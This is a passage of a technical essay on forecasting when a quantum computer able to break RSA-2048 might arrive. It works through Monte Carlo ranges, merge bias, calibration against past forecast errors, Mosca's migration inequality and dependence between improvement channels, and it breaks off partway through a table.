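The best gates and the biggest arrays come from different experiments, so we can't combine the 11,000 atoms with the 0.15% error rate and conclude that neutral-atom computers are nearly ready. Jin and colleagues, for example, tested their gate on an array of seven pairs of traps. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) explains that keeping errors low is harder in a large array, because atoms disturb one another and the laser light and traps vary from place to place.

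Speed also trades off against other improvements. At room temperature, thermal radiation can leave atoms in unwanted Rydberg states that disturb later gates elsewhere in the array. Jin and colleagues note that operators can reduce these errors by spacing gates further apart in distance and time, but running fewer gates at once slows the computer. Laser power is also limited, and spreading the same power over more atoms would presumably slow each gate, giving the atoms more time to move.

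Basing a forecast on a single existing machine can make it too pessimistic, though. Growing from 14 traps to 10,000 would take 13 years at the historical rate, but the Princeton team chose a small array to test a gate and could borrow methods that other groups have used for larger ones. Their present lenses have room for a few hundred traps. They estimate that their refrigerator could handle more than 10,000, since each trap would add about 30 microwatts of heat and the coldest stage can remove about 0.4 watts. Those figures allow roughly 13,000 traps, which would hold about 7,300 atoms if 55% of them were filled, as they are now.

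The best starting point for a new forecast would be a series of experiments that report gate errors across a large array, with the error and the array size measured on the same machine. Without such a series, a forecaster can at least update the forecast for gate error. At the rate Le Régent fitted, the error would take about 1.3 years to fall from 0.15% to 0.1%, reaching that level around 2028. But between 2023 and 2026 the best error fell only from 0.20% to 0.15%, about a third of that rate. If the slower pace continues, reaching 0.1% will take 4.2 years, until around 2030 or 2031.

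The slowdown was already visible in 2025. Le Régent noted that recent errors for neutral atoms, ion traps and superconducting circuits were all above their trend lines. The neutral-atom trend still explained 89% of the variation in past errors (on a logarithmic scale), so the slowdown was hard to detect from how well the trend fit the whole history.

Better cooling could meet the error-rate requirement before both of these dates, since Jin and colleagues predict an error rate of 0.07% from a cooling method that other groups already use. The qubit requirement might then be the last one met. Live Science's *Japan switches on its first full-stack room-temperature quantum computer* reports that Shunkai, a Japanese neutral-atom machine, is supposed to reach 10,000 qubits by March 2031. If no other neutral-atom machine reached that number sooner, this route would arrive about six years later than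 the trends suggested.

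## Turning ranges into a probability of arrival by a given year

All the RSA-2048 dates so far come from single values for the rates. A forecaster who is unsure of the rates can give each one a range instead, and let a computer work out what the ranges imply for the arrival date. The usual method is a Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain input.
2. Draw one value from each distribution.
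3. Calculate τ for every channel from those values.
4. Add the largest τ to the start date and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.
6. For each year, count the share of runs in which the machine has arrived. This share is P(T ≤ year).

Suppose one draw for the RSA-2048 model gives rates of 1.4 for logical qubits, 0.7 for the decoder, 0.5 for gate error and 0.3 for code efficiency. The four channels then take 4.9, 5.8, 2.2 and 3.7 years to reach their thresholds, so the decoder comes last and the machine arrives in late 2031. In the next draw, a different channel may come last. With 10,000 draws, the random error in a probability near 50% is about half a percentage point. More draws reduce that error but don't correct badly chosen ranges.

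### A worked example for RSA-2048

The ranges in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. The required factors stay fixed and A is 1. Each rate follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is the rate that Grover and colleagues use, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.4, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the true rate is within a factor of 1.5 of the median. For logical qubits, that range is 0.74 to 1.64 e-folds a year.

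When a rate is lognormal, the channel time is lognormal too, with the same spread. The probability that one channel is ready within t years is therefore

**P(τ ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t / median τ) / 0.4)**

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the channels are independent, the probability that all of them are ready is the product:

**P(T ≤ t) = P(τ₁ ≤ t) × P(τ₂ ≤ t) × P(τ₃ ≤ t) × P(τ₄ ≤ t)**

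(Channels that share causes need a different calculation.) The product rule gives the same answer as an endless simulation, without the random error:

| Channel | Ready by start of 2030 | By end of 2030 | By 2032.3 | By start of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 13% | 28% | 50% | 82% |
| Decoder delay | 48% | 69% | 86% | 98% |
| Gate error | 83% | 93% | 98% | over 99% |
| Code efficiency | 83% | 93% | 98% | over 99% |
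| All four | 4% | 17% | 41% | 79% |

Forecasters should specify whether they mean the start or the end of a year. The chance of arrival is 4% by the start of 2030 but 17% by the end of 2030, the US federal deadline for key exchange.

The median arrival date is about 2032.8, with a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after late 2036. The late side of the distribution is longer because the rate is in the denominator of the formula. Doubling the rate for logical qubits shortens the wait by 3.1 years, while halving it lengthens the wait by 6.3 years.

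A simulation can also draw the required factors at random, which matters most when nobody knows how demanding the target is. Anders Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model was an early application of this kind of simulation to a future technology, brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain. An emulation would need enough computing power, good enough brain scans and enough neuroscience. The computing power needed depends on how finely the software has to model the brain, so a forecaster would draw the level of detail as well as the rates of progress.

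Some inputs have to be drawn together. If the growth rate for logical qubits comes from IBM's roadmap, a higher starting count means a lower rate. A simulation that draws the two separately will sometimes combine a high count with a high rate and project machines far ahead of the roadmap.

### Why the single-value date is too early

The single-value forecast for RSA-2048 was 2032.3, but in this example the machine has only a 41% chance of arriving by then. The logical qubits have an even chance of being ready by that date. The other three channels will probably be ready too, but each could be late, and any one of them can delay the machine. This effect, called merge bias, makes the single-value date about half a year earlier than the median arrival date in this example.

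Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, explains the effect with dice. If two tasks each take as many days as a die shows, and the next task can't start until both are finished, the average wait is about 4.5 days, the average of the higher die, even though each task still averages 3.5 days. With ten tasks, there is an 84% chance that at least one takes six days.

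The designers of PERT, the scheduling method from the Polaris missile programme, knew about this problem. Their method added up the average durations along the longest path and ignored the other paths. According to Ballesteros-Pérez, they admitted in 1959 that this made the expected times too small. One of them, Charles Clark, later worked on a correction. *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables* (Clark, 1961) gives formulas and tables for the largest of several normally distributed quantities. The formulas handle two variables directly and more than two approximately, by combining them step by step.

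For two independent channels, the average joint finish comes later than the slower channel's own average by

**a × φ(g / a) − g × Φ(−g / a)**

where g is the gap between the two averages, a is the square root of the sum of the two variances, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. If each channel has a standard deviation of two years, the extra delay is:

| Gap between the channels' average times | Extra delay from merging |
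|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 years | 0.4 years |
| 4 years | 0.1 years |

Merge bias matters when channels are nearly tied and uncertain, but hardly matters when one channel is far behind the rest. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) reached the same conclusion about PERT in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, which the US Air Force commissioned from the RAND Corporation because PERT forecasts kept erring in the same direction. According to Ballesteros-Pérez's summary of their results, PERT's average is too optimistic unless one path is clearly the longest, and PERT also overstates the spread around that average.

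*Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes an actual project with several parallel paths of similar length and large uncertainty. The PERT calculation gave a very good chance of finishing on time when the real chance was very poor.

Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, separates merge bias from another common error. His example has three identical paths, each with the same five tasks, and three methods give different durations:

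| Method | Duration |
|---|---|
| Adding up the planned durations on one path | 17 days |
| PERT, adding up the average durations on one path | 21 days |
| Simulating all three paths | 24 days |

The gap between 17 and 21 days arises because the tasks' average durations are longer than their planned ones, and it would exist even with only one path. The gap between 21 and 24 days is merge bias. Each path has about a 45% chance of finishing within 21 days, so the chance that all three do is 0.45³, or about 9%.

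A forecast for RSA-2048 can contain both errors. If a company's roadmap gives the date it expects when work goes well, the rate derived from it is too high even for the logical qubits alone. Merge bias delays the actual arrival further. The example above corrects only for merge bias, because it still uses IBM's rate as the median.

GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives similar arithmetic for construction. Two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time have a 36% chance of both doing so, and a third such test lowers the chance to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship for which nobody had run a schedule risk analysis. Its most worrying milestone had 57 activities leading into it. Even if each activity had a 99% chance of being on time, independently of the others, the milestone would have only a 56% chance.

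### What uncertainty does to a speed-up

Merge bias changes some of the earlier conclusions about faster progress. Doubling the decoder's rate had no effect on the single-value date, but it moves the median from 2032.8 to 2032.4 and raises the chance of arrival by 2032.3 from 41% to 48%. This is because, at its original rate, the decoder is the last channel to reach its threshold in some of the draws.

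Speeding up the logical qubits helps more, but less than in the single-value calculation. A factor of 1.53 brings the single-value date forward by 2.2 years, to 2030.1, but moves the median by only 1.5 years, from 2032.8 to 2031.3. The chance of arrival by 2030.1 is 18%, because the logical qubits and the decoder each have an even chance of being ready by then and the other two channels could also be late.

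A simulation can record which channel reaches its threshold last in each draw. In this example, the logical qubits come last in about 72% of draws, the decoder in 20%, and gate error and code efficiency in 4% each. These shares are more informative than naming one binding channel. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* lists picking the wrong critical path and giving optimistic completion times as known faults of PERT's approximations.

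Some modelling disputes have little effect on these shares. For example, code efficiency probably shouldn't be a separate channel, but removing it raises the chance of arrival by 2032.3 only from 41% to 42%.

### Setting the ranges from past errors

The spread of 0.4 was invented. It would be better to base it on how far similar forecasts have missed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured such misses using historical costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. For each technology, they pretended to be at some date in the past, estimated the rate of improvement from the previous few years, and forecast the cost in every later year with data. Using rates based on the latest five annual changes, they made 8,212 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

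They treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Forecast errors therefore grow with time even if the forecaster knows the steady rate exactly. Their formula for the expected squared error, in e-folds, is

**K² × (m − 1) / (m − 3) × (h + h² / m)**

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate, and h is the number of years ahead. (They write h as τ, but τ has another meaning in this model.) The h term comes from the accumulating shocks. The h² / m term comes from error in the estimated rate, and it becomes the larger of the two at long horizons because a wrong rate adds the same error every year. The fraction in the middle accounts for estimating K from the same short record.

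Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have bigger shocks, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DNA sequencing, the fastest in their data, improved by 0.84 e-folds a year with shocks of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond suggest the pattern may arise because investors face a trade-off between risk and return, or because faster improvement amplifies the fluctuations.

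This relationship makes it possible to check the invented spread for logical qubits. At a rate of 1.1, K would be about 0.86. The single-value forecast expects 6.9 e-folds of growth over 6.3 years. The typical error over that period would be:

| Length of the record | Typical error in e-folds | As a share of the expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yearly changes | 4.6 | 66% |
| 20 yearly changes | 2.6 | 38% |

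A spread of 0.4 is about right for a technology with a 20-year record. Logical qubits have a much shorter record, so their range should probably be wider. This calculation extrapolates beyond the evidence, because a rate of 1.1 is higher than any in the data, and the data measure costs rather than counts of working qubits. But there's no obvious reason to expect a newer and faster technology to be more predictable.

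The same spread is even less suitable for channels that require only small factors. Gate error needs only 1.1 e-folds of improvement, and with five years of data the typical error over 2.7 years would be 0.9 e-folds. Good and bad years partly cancel out over a long period, but a small target allows less time for this, so one bad year can offset most of the expected progress.

Greater uncertainty makes both very early and late arrival more likely. Widening the spread from 0.4 to 0.6 for all four channels raises the chance of arrival by the start of 2030 from 4% to 6%, but lowers the chance by 2032.3 from 41% to 32% and the chance by the start of 2035 from 79% to 63%.

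Even these ranges may be too narrow, because the simple formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, which makes errors grow faster. Their more complicated version of the formula allows for this.

The other reason is how they chose the technologies. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster looking at a new technology doesn't know yet whether it would have been one of those dropped.

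A forecaster shouldn't narrow the range just because a second method gives the same date. A common alternative to extrapolating over time is Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their errors usually have the same direction and a similar size. If both give 2033, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that 2033 is right.

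### Rates near zero

As a rate approaches zero, the channel time ln(F) / (A × r) grows without limit. The choice of distribution for the rate therefore has a large effect on the late end of the forecast. Take the gate-error channel, with a required factor of 3, and compare two distributions that both have a median rate of 0.4:

| Distribution of the rate | Median wait | Chance that the wait exceeds 10 years |
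|---|---|---|
| Lognormal with a spread of 0.4 | 2.7 years | less than 0.1% |
| Any value from 0 to 0.8, equally likely | 2.7 years | 14% |

With the second distribution, the chance of waiting longer than t years is 1.37 / t (for t ≥ 1.37), so it only halves each time t doubles. The average wait is infinite. In a simulation, the average would never settle, because it would jump whenever a draw landed very close to zero. The median and the other percentiles do settle, which is a good reason to report them instead.

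If only gate error uses the second distribution, the chance that all four channels are ready by the start of 2035 falls from 79% to 67%. That is a large effect for a channel with 3.5 years of slack in the single-value forecast.

The shape of the distribution matters more in the four-channel model than in project scheduling, where MacCrimmon and Ryavec found that replacing PERT's usual distribution with a triangular one would give almost the same results. The duration of a path in a construction schedule is the sum of many task durations, and sums tend towards a bell curve whatever the shape of the parts. Ballesteros-Pérez shows that three tasks in a row are enough to remove most of the difference. Each channel in the four-channel model is a single calculation with an uncertain rate in the denominator, so there is no sum to smooth out the shape.

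A lognormal distribution has the opposite weakness, since it makes rates near zero almost impossible. If a forecaster thinks a channel could stall completely, it's clearer to add that possibility separately. With a 10% chance that logical qubits stall before reaching 1,400, every probability in the final row of the first table falls by a tenth of its value. The chance of arrival by the start of 2035 becomes 71%, and the probability never exceeds 90%, however far ahead the forecast goes. A probability curve that rises to 100% implies that the technology will eventually work.

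### Ranges that leave out delay

Grover and colleagues also propose turning their four-channel model into a distribution over T. They say a forecaster can use ranges for the acceleration factors and, where appropriate, for the required factors and rates. But in their own calculation only the acceleration factors vary, and all four ranges start at 1.

The date must therefore fall between 2029.1, if every factor is at its highest value, and 2032.3, if every factor is 1, so P(T ≤ 2032.3) is 100%. With ranges that also allow rates below the baseline, the same four channels gave a probability of 41%.

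A low value of 1 means that AI doesn't help and progress continues at the baseline rates, so the ranges don't allow for delay. That would be cautious enough if the baseline rates were certain, but the most important one comes from a company's roadmap. Grover and colleagues themselves list missed roadmap milestones and stalled error rates among the events that could move the date later.

The simplest fix is to put a two-sided range on the baseline rate and use the acceleration factor only for the effect of AI. A forecaster who wants a single factor could instead let it fall below 1. At 0.7, for example, the logical qubits would take 9.0 years and arrive at the start of 2035.

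### When a spread isn't a calibrated probability

The probabilities that Grover and colleagues publish come from another model, in which the ranges do run in both directions. This model doesn't have four channels. It has one hardware trend, plus a software trend in the scenarios where advanced AI arrives, and RSA-2048 becomes breakable when their combined effect crosses a fixed line. With 40,000 draws for each scenario, the results for RSA-2048 are:

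| Scenario | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 2031.8 | 2033.0 | 2034.5 | 95% |
| Most aggressive AI scenario | 2029.8 | 2030.5 | 2031.2 | 100% |

The median without AI is half a year later than the model's single-value date of 2032.5. One likely cause is the range for hardware growth, which extends further below its central value of 20% a year (to 10%) than above it (to 25%). Merge bias isn't a cause, because there is only one trend.

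These figures look more certain than the 79% from the four-channel example, but neither calculation contains evidence about which is right. Most inputs in the published model vary by plus or minus 25% around central values that Grover and colleagues chose rather than measured. They say that the simulation "adds no evidence" and that different ranges would give different curves. The 100% in the second row means only that, under the aggressive scenario, all or almost all of the draws gave an arrival date no later than 2035. An overall probability would also need a weight for each scenario, which they don't provide.

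A probability is calibrated if events with a stated chance of 70% happen about 70% of the time. A distribution over chosen inputs is not guaranteed to be calibrated, even if a computer draws from it 40,000 times. Farmer and Lafond come much closer to calibration because they compared their predicted range of errors with the actual errors of thousands of forecasts. This lets them estimate, for example, about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. Such estimates apply only to technologies like those in their data.

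The problem is harder to see when a forecaster fits a model to a scenario. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) needs a growth curve for humanoid robots, for which there are no good global records. It starts from an estimate of 10,000 robots in 2025 and a projection of a billion in 2050, and takes the timing in between from a bank's scenario for the United States. A curve can fit these points closely, but since the fit only measures how well the curve reproduces the scenario, it isn't evidence that anyone can predict robot numbers.

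Zaccone and colleagues call the fitted values scenario parameters and report that the date on which robots outnumber people depends strongly on the scenario. Across their uncertainty analysis, they get a more robust result for the condition under which robots that help build other robots increase their own numbers. Similarly, the order in which channels finish may be more reliable than the date. In the RSA-2048 example, the logical qubits come last in most draws, even though the arrival date varies by many years.

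### Using the probability to decide when to act

Organisations that hold secrets need to know whether to change their encryption before a CRQC arrives. The usual rule is an inequality from the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Let X be the number of years for which data must stay secret, Y the years needed to move to new encryption, and Z the years until a CRQC exists. Data is at risk if

**X + Y > Z**

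We add the two times because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. If an organisation needs Y years to change its encryption, data sent on the last day before the change has to stay secret for X more years, until X + Y years from now. If the machine arrives before then, the attacker can read data that is still sensitive.

Z is uncertain, so the useful quantity is the probability that Z is less than X + Y, which a forecaster can read directly from P(T ≤ year). Grover and colleagues give typical values of X and Y for several kinds of data. The last column combines them with the invented four-channel example, counting "months" as half a year:

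| Data | X (years) | Y (years) | Chance that the machine arrives in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | 5–10 | months to 2 | 26% to 94% |
| Health records | 25–50 or more | 2–5 | over 99% |
| National security | 25–75 or more | 5–10 or more | over 99% |

For health records, the details of the forecast hardly matter. The chance of arrival stays very high when the ranges are widened, and it is still about 90% after adding a 10% chance of a permanent stall. The forecast matters most for data with a short life, where a few years' difference in Z can change the decision.

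Strictly, this table needs the date for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography rather than RSA-2048. In TLS 1.3, the current standard for secure web connections, RSA helps to prove a server's identity but is no longer used to exchange secret keys. That exchange depends on elliptic curves, which Shor's algorithm also breaks. Grover and colleagues cite a design that needs 1,193 logical qubits for a common elliptic curve, compared with 1,400 for RSA-2048. At a rate of 1.1, that difference shifts the date by less than two months, so the RSA-2048 date is close enough for an illustration.

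Grover and colleagues make a much stronger claim about the inequality, which is that any nonzero probability of a CRQC within the secrecy period X makes it rational to migrate today. Elsewhere in the paper, they require a "statistically significant" probability. This is a different standard and an odd one, because statistical significance applies to data and there are no data on CRQC arrivals.

The stronger claim can't be right if taken literally. A lognormal distribution gives some probability to every future date. In the four-channel example, the chance that the machine arrives by the end of 2026 is less than one in ten trillion, but not zero. A rule that treats this the same as a 90% chance makes the forecast pointless, since no plausible forecast would justify waiting.

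A decision has to compare costs as well. If p is the probability that an attacker reads the data while it's still sensitive, L is the loss if that happens, and C is the extra cost of migrating now instead of later, then migrating now is worthwhile when

**p × L > C**

or when p is greater than C / L. If the loss would be $10 million and migrating early costs an extra $1 million, p has to exceed 10%. If the loss would be $1 billion, 0.1% is enough. The claim is therefore nearly true for organisations with very valuable secrets and a cheap way to migrate, but only because their threshold is low.

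The probability p is also smaller than the probability that a machine exists, because an attacker must have recorded the traffic and think it worth decrypting. At about five days per RSA-2048 key, an early machine could break roughly 70 keys a year, so its owner would presumably start with government and military secrets. A shop's card payments from 2027 may stay safe long after the first CRQC is built, unless later machines are much faster or more numerous.

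Other considerations favour migrating sooner. Each year of waiting puts more data at risk, because migration can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. Organisations may also underestimate Y, since migration has many parallel tasks and is itself subject to merge bias. Some organisations must also meet a regulator's deadline.

For digital signatures, the condition becomes Y > Z. There is no secrecy period, because breaking a signature key lets an attacker impersonate its owner from then on but doesn't reveal old messages. In the four-channel example, an organisation that starts replacing its signature keys in January 2026 and needs five years would have a 17% chance of finishing too late. If the keys are built into equipment that takes ten years to replace, the chance is 87%.

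## Allowing for improvements that depend on one another

In the four-channel example, the 41% chance of a machine by 2032.3 comes from multiplying the channels' separate probabilities, which is correct only if the channels are independent. They may not be, because a shared cause, such as a funding boom, can speed up several channels at once. There can also be a physical link between channels, where progress in one changes how far another has to improve. For example, better gates reduce the number of physical qubits needed. A forecaster accounts for shared causes by changing how the simulation draws the rates, and for physical links by changing the thresholds.

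### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Funding is probably the clearest shared cause. Sevilla and Riedel cite a warning from the US National Academies that progress in quantum computing may not be exponential unless funding keeps growing. Sales of each improved generation of classical chips largely paid for the development of the next. Quantum computers don't yet have a comparable market, so a loss of investor interest could slow work on qubits, gates, codes and decoders together. A shortage of trained engineers could do the same, and AI could speed up all four.

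Nobody has measured how strongly the four channels move together. But even without knowing this, a forecaster can work out the highest and lowest possible values of the joint probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that each of n channels is ready by some date, then

**p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all ready) ≤ smallest p**

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. The upper limit holds because all the channels can't be ready more often than the least likely one is. The lower limit comes from adding up the chances of being late. At 2032.3 these are 50% for logical qubits, 14% for the decoder, and 2% each for gate error and code efficiency. If no two channels were ever late together, at least one would be late 68% of the time, which leaves 32%.

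| Date | Lowest possible | Independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | 0% | 4% | 13% |
| End of 2030 | 0% | 17% | 28% |
| 2032.3 | 32% | 41% | 50% |
| Start of 2035 | 79% | 79% | 82% |

Dependence between the improvements matters most for early dates. An early arrival requires several of them to beat their expected times, which is much more likely if the same cause speeds them all up. By 2035 the decoder, gates and codes are very likely to be ready anyway, so the probability of arrival by then depends almost entirely on the logical qubits.

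The highest values apply when a single cause controls all four rates. Since every rate in the example has the same spread, the logical qubits would then come last in every draw, and the median arrival date would be 2032.3 instead of 2032.8. Merge bias disappears because no other channel is late when the logical qubits are on time.

The lowest values require that two channels never be late together. Competition for a fixed budget could make joint delays less common, since money spent on larger chips isn't available for decoders. But it's hard to see how competition could rule them out, so the true figure is unlikely to be near the lower bound.

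### Simulating a shared factor

To get a figure between these extremes, a forecaster can add one shared random number to the simulation. In each run:

1. Draw a number Z from a standard bell curve and use it for every channel.
2. Draw another number E from the same curve separately for each channel.
3. Set each channel's rate to its median × e<sup>0.4 × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × E)</sup>.
4. Calculate the channel times and take the largest, as before.

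ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of any two rates. At 0 the channels are independent, and at 1 they are all faster or slower than their medians by the same factor. The square roots keep each channel's spread at 0.4, so changing ρ affects only how the channels move together. With ρ = 0.5, a draw of Z = 1 makes every channel about a third faster than its median, before the separate numbers raise or lower each channel's rate.

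At ρ = 0.5, the chance of arrival is 10% by the start of 2030, 25% by the end of 2030, 47% by 2032.3 and 81% by the start of 2035. These figures are closer to the upper bounds than to the independent results, so even moderate dependence produces most of the possible increase. The median arrival date is about 2032.5.

The channels can respond to different degrees. More money might speed up chip fabrication more than decoder design, for instance, and a forecaster could represent this by giving Z a larger weight for logical qubits.

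If a cause already has its own input in the model, the simulation should draw that input once per run and use it for every channel the cause affects. Suppose AI either gives each channel its high acceleration factor from Grover and colleagues or doesn't help at all, with equal probability. A machine by early 2029 requires the high factor for both logical qubits and the decoder. Both get it in a quarter of runs if the simulation draws separately for each channel, but in half of runs if a single draw applies to all channels.

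Grover and colleagues' published probabilities come from a separate model. It draws the date when advanced AI arrives, but that date affects only the software trend. An early arrival doesn't make hardware improve faster, although their four-channel model assumes that AI speeds up hardware engineering.

Permanent stalls, which the forecaster adds separately, can also share a cause. Suppose each of the four channels has a 10% chance of stalling. If the stalls are independent, the chance that the machine ever arrives is at most 66%. If all four would stall together, perhaps because governments and investors gave up, that chance is at most 90%.

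Dependence has a different effect when a forecast adds times together. *Quantum Horizon* estimates when a quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin. In its simulation, the number of physical qubits doubles every 1.0 to 2.5 years, and the number required halves every 4 to 20 years. The simulation then adds 2 to 12 years for turning enough qubits into a working machine.

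The gap is roughly 450-fold even for the most optimistic resource estimate. The machine arrives in 2035, after about 9 years, if all three inputs are at their fastest, and in 2058, after about 32 years, if all three are at their slowest. Inputs drawn independently are seldom all near the same extreme, but they would be more often if they shared a cause. Dependence between the two waiting times wouldn't change the average date, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but it would make both very early and very late dates more likely.

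### Dependence between routes

For routes, the effect goes the other way. The machine needs every channel in a route, so it helps if they succeed together. But an attacker needs only one route, so it helps if the routes fail at different times. If three routes each have a 30% chance of producing a machine by some date, the chance that at least one does is:

| Relationship between the routes | Chance that at least one succeeds |
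|---|---|
| All succeed or fail together | 30% |
| Correlation of 0.5, simulated with a shared factor | 53% |
| Independent | 66% |
| No two ever succeed together | 90% |

If three improvements each have a 30% chance of missing their threshold by a given date, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With or without independence, the chance of at least one miss is no lower than the largest of the separate probabilities and no higher than their sum, or 100% if the sum exceeds that.

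Mothukuri and Parizi point to progress with superconducting circuits, neutral atoms and trapped ions, and conclude that fault-tolerant quantum computing doesn't depend on any single approach. This is a good reason to include several approaches, but it doesn't show that they are independent. All three rely on error correction, so an unexpected problem with running it at large scale could delay them all.

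Quantum computing projects can also share advances. Gidney developed his 2025 method for superconducting hardware. But Dallaire-Demers and colleagues say the Caltech design for neutral atoms combines that method with denser codes and needs only about 13,000 atoms to break RSA-2048. They expect breakthroughs on one platform to inform designs on others. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* describes another way advances could spread, in which late entrants try to catch up quickly through stolen intellectual property or industrial espionage.

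A shared cause therefore has two opposing effects on a forecast with several routes. It makes each route more likely to succeed, because the channels within it move together, but it also makes the routes more likely to fail together. Suppose there are two routes, each with the same channel times as the four-channel example:

| Date | Everything independent | Everything moves together |
|---|---|---|
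| Start of 2030 | 8% | 13% |
| 2032.3 | 65% | 50% |
| Start of 2035 | 96% | 82% |

Full dependence raises the chance of a very early machine but lowers the chance of one by 2035. A forecaster who assumed independence would be too confident that the second route will make up for a delay in the first.

### When one improvement changes another's threshold

Physical links would matter even if the forecaster knew every rate exactly. To measure the link between gate errors and qubit numbers, a forecaster can use the surface-code formula with a threshold of 1% and a constant of roughly 0.1, the value that Dallaire-Demers and colleagues give:

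p<sub>L</sub> ≈ 0.1 × (p / 0.01)<sup>(d+1)/2</sup>

Rearranging the formula gives the code distance needed for a chosen logical error rate:

**d = 2 × ln(0.1 / p<sub>L</sub>) / ln(0.01 / p) − 1**

Suppose the target is a logical error rate of 10<sup>−12</sup>. A run with 2.7 billion Toffoli gates would then have about a 0.3% chance of an error in one of them. Rounding d up to the next odd number, as is usual for these codes, and using 2d² physical qubits per logical qubit gives:

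| Gate error rate | Code distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for 1,400 logical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73 | 10,700 | 14.9 million |
| 0.2% | 31 | 1,900 | 2.7 million |
| 0.1% | 21 | 880 | 1.2 million |
| 0.05% | 17 | 580 | 0.8 million |
| 0.01% | 11 | 240 | 0.3 million |

These totals leave out the space for making magic states and moving data. They also assume the same code for every logical qubit, whereas Gidney's 2025 design stores idle qubits more densely. A real run would need a stricter target, because idle logical qubits can fail too. But the pattern would be the same. Reducing gate errors from 0.1% to 0.01% cuts the number of physical qubits by almost three quarters.

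The requirement is therefore a curve of acceptable combinations. A machine with 3 million qubits and a 0.2% error rate is good enough, and so is one with 400,000 qubits and a 0.01% error rate. Separate thresholds of 1.2 million qubits and a 0.1% error rate would rule out both.

This can change the forecast date. Suppose a machine in 2026 has 1,100 physical qubits and a 0.3% error rate, and that the qubit count grows at 1.0 e-folds a year while the error rate falls at 0.4. With separate thresholds, the error rate reaches its threshold after 2.7 years and the qubit count after 7.0, so the machine arrives in early 2033. But the error rate keeps falling while the qubit count grows. After 6.1 years it is about 0.03%, so the machine needs only 470,000 qubits, which it has by then, and it arrives nearly a year earlier.

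The difference is even greater if gate errors stop improving at 0.2%. Under separate thresholds the machine never arrives, because its error rate never falls to 0.1%, whereas under the curve it arrives in 7.8 years, when it has 2.7 million qubits. If the separate thresholds mark a point on the curve, they can't give an earlier date than the curve does, because any machine that meets both thresholds is also on the acceptable side of the curve.

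In a simulation, the forecaster draws the two rates as usual, projects both quantities forward, and records when the machine first has enough qubits for its current error rate. Faster progress in either quantity brings the date forward, so there is no longer a single binding channel.

Gate errors also affect running time. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues estimate the length of a run as the time needed to carry out the steps in order or the time needed to produce enough magic states, whichever is longer. The first is proportional to the code distance, so going from d = 21 to d = 11 would nearly halve it. Adding magic-state factories shortens the second but takes up qubits. If the attack has to finish by a deadline, the curve therefore gains another dimension.

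Dallaire-Demers and colleagues give two examples of breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. With an error rate of 0.1% and an error-correction cycle of 1.5 microseconds, the attack takes several million qubits and several days. With an error rate of 0.02% and a cycle of 0.2 microseconds, it could take under a million qubits and only hours, if magic-state production also improves.

Each route has its own curve. For cat qubits protected by a simple repetition code, the number of physical qubits per logical qubit grows in proportion to the code distance d rather than d², so reducing d saves a smaller fraction of the qubits.

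In orbital data centres, chip efficiency is also physically linked in the same way to the area of solar panels and radiators needed. Turyshev's one-megawatt design needs about 5,640 square metres of panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so chips that did the same work with half the power would roughly halve both areas. A forecast with fixed thresholds for panels and radiators would leave out this effect.

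### Sevilla and Riedel's combined measure

Sevilla and Riedel deal with the link between qubit numbers and error rates by combining them into one measure, which they call generalized logical qubits. It estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support:

**generalized logical qubits = physical qubits / overhead**

**overhead = [4 × log(√10 × p / p<sub>L</sub>) / log(0.01 / p) + 1]²**

They use a slightly different version of the surface-code formula and count (2d − 1)² physical qubits per logical qubit, roughly twice as many as above. They also set p<sub>L</sub> at 10<sup>−18</sup>, a much stricter target. The overhead at a gate error rate of 0.1% is therefore 3,969, and a machine with 1,000 physical qubits at that error rate would score 0.25.

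Fractions like this are useful because they can show progress before a machine has even one true logical qubit. The best 2019 machine in their data scored about 0.006. But the measure is undefined for machines with error rates above 1%, which left only 12 data points.

The measure doesn't grow steadily even if both of its inputs improve exponentially. Each halving of the error rate helps less than the one before:

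| Gate error rate | Overhead before | Overhead after | Gain in logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 0.25% | 46,800 | 11,400 | 4.1 times |
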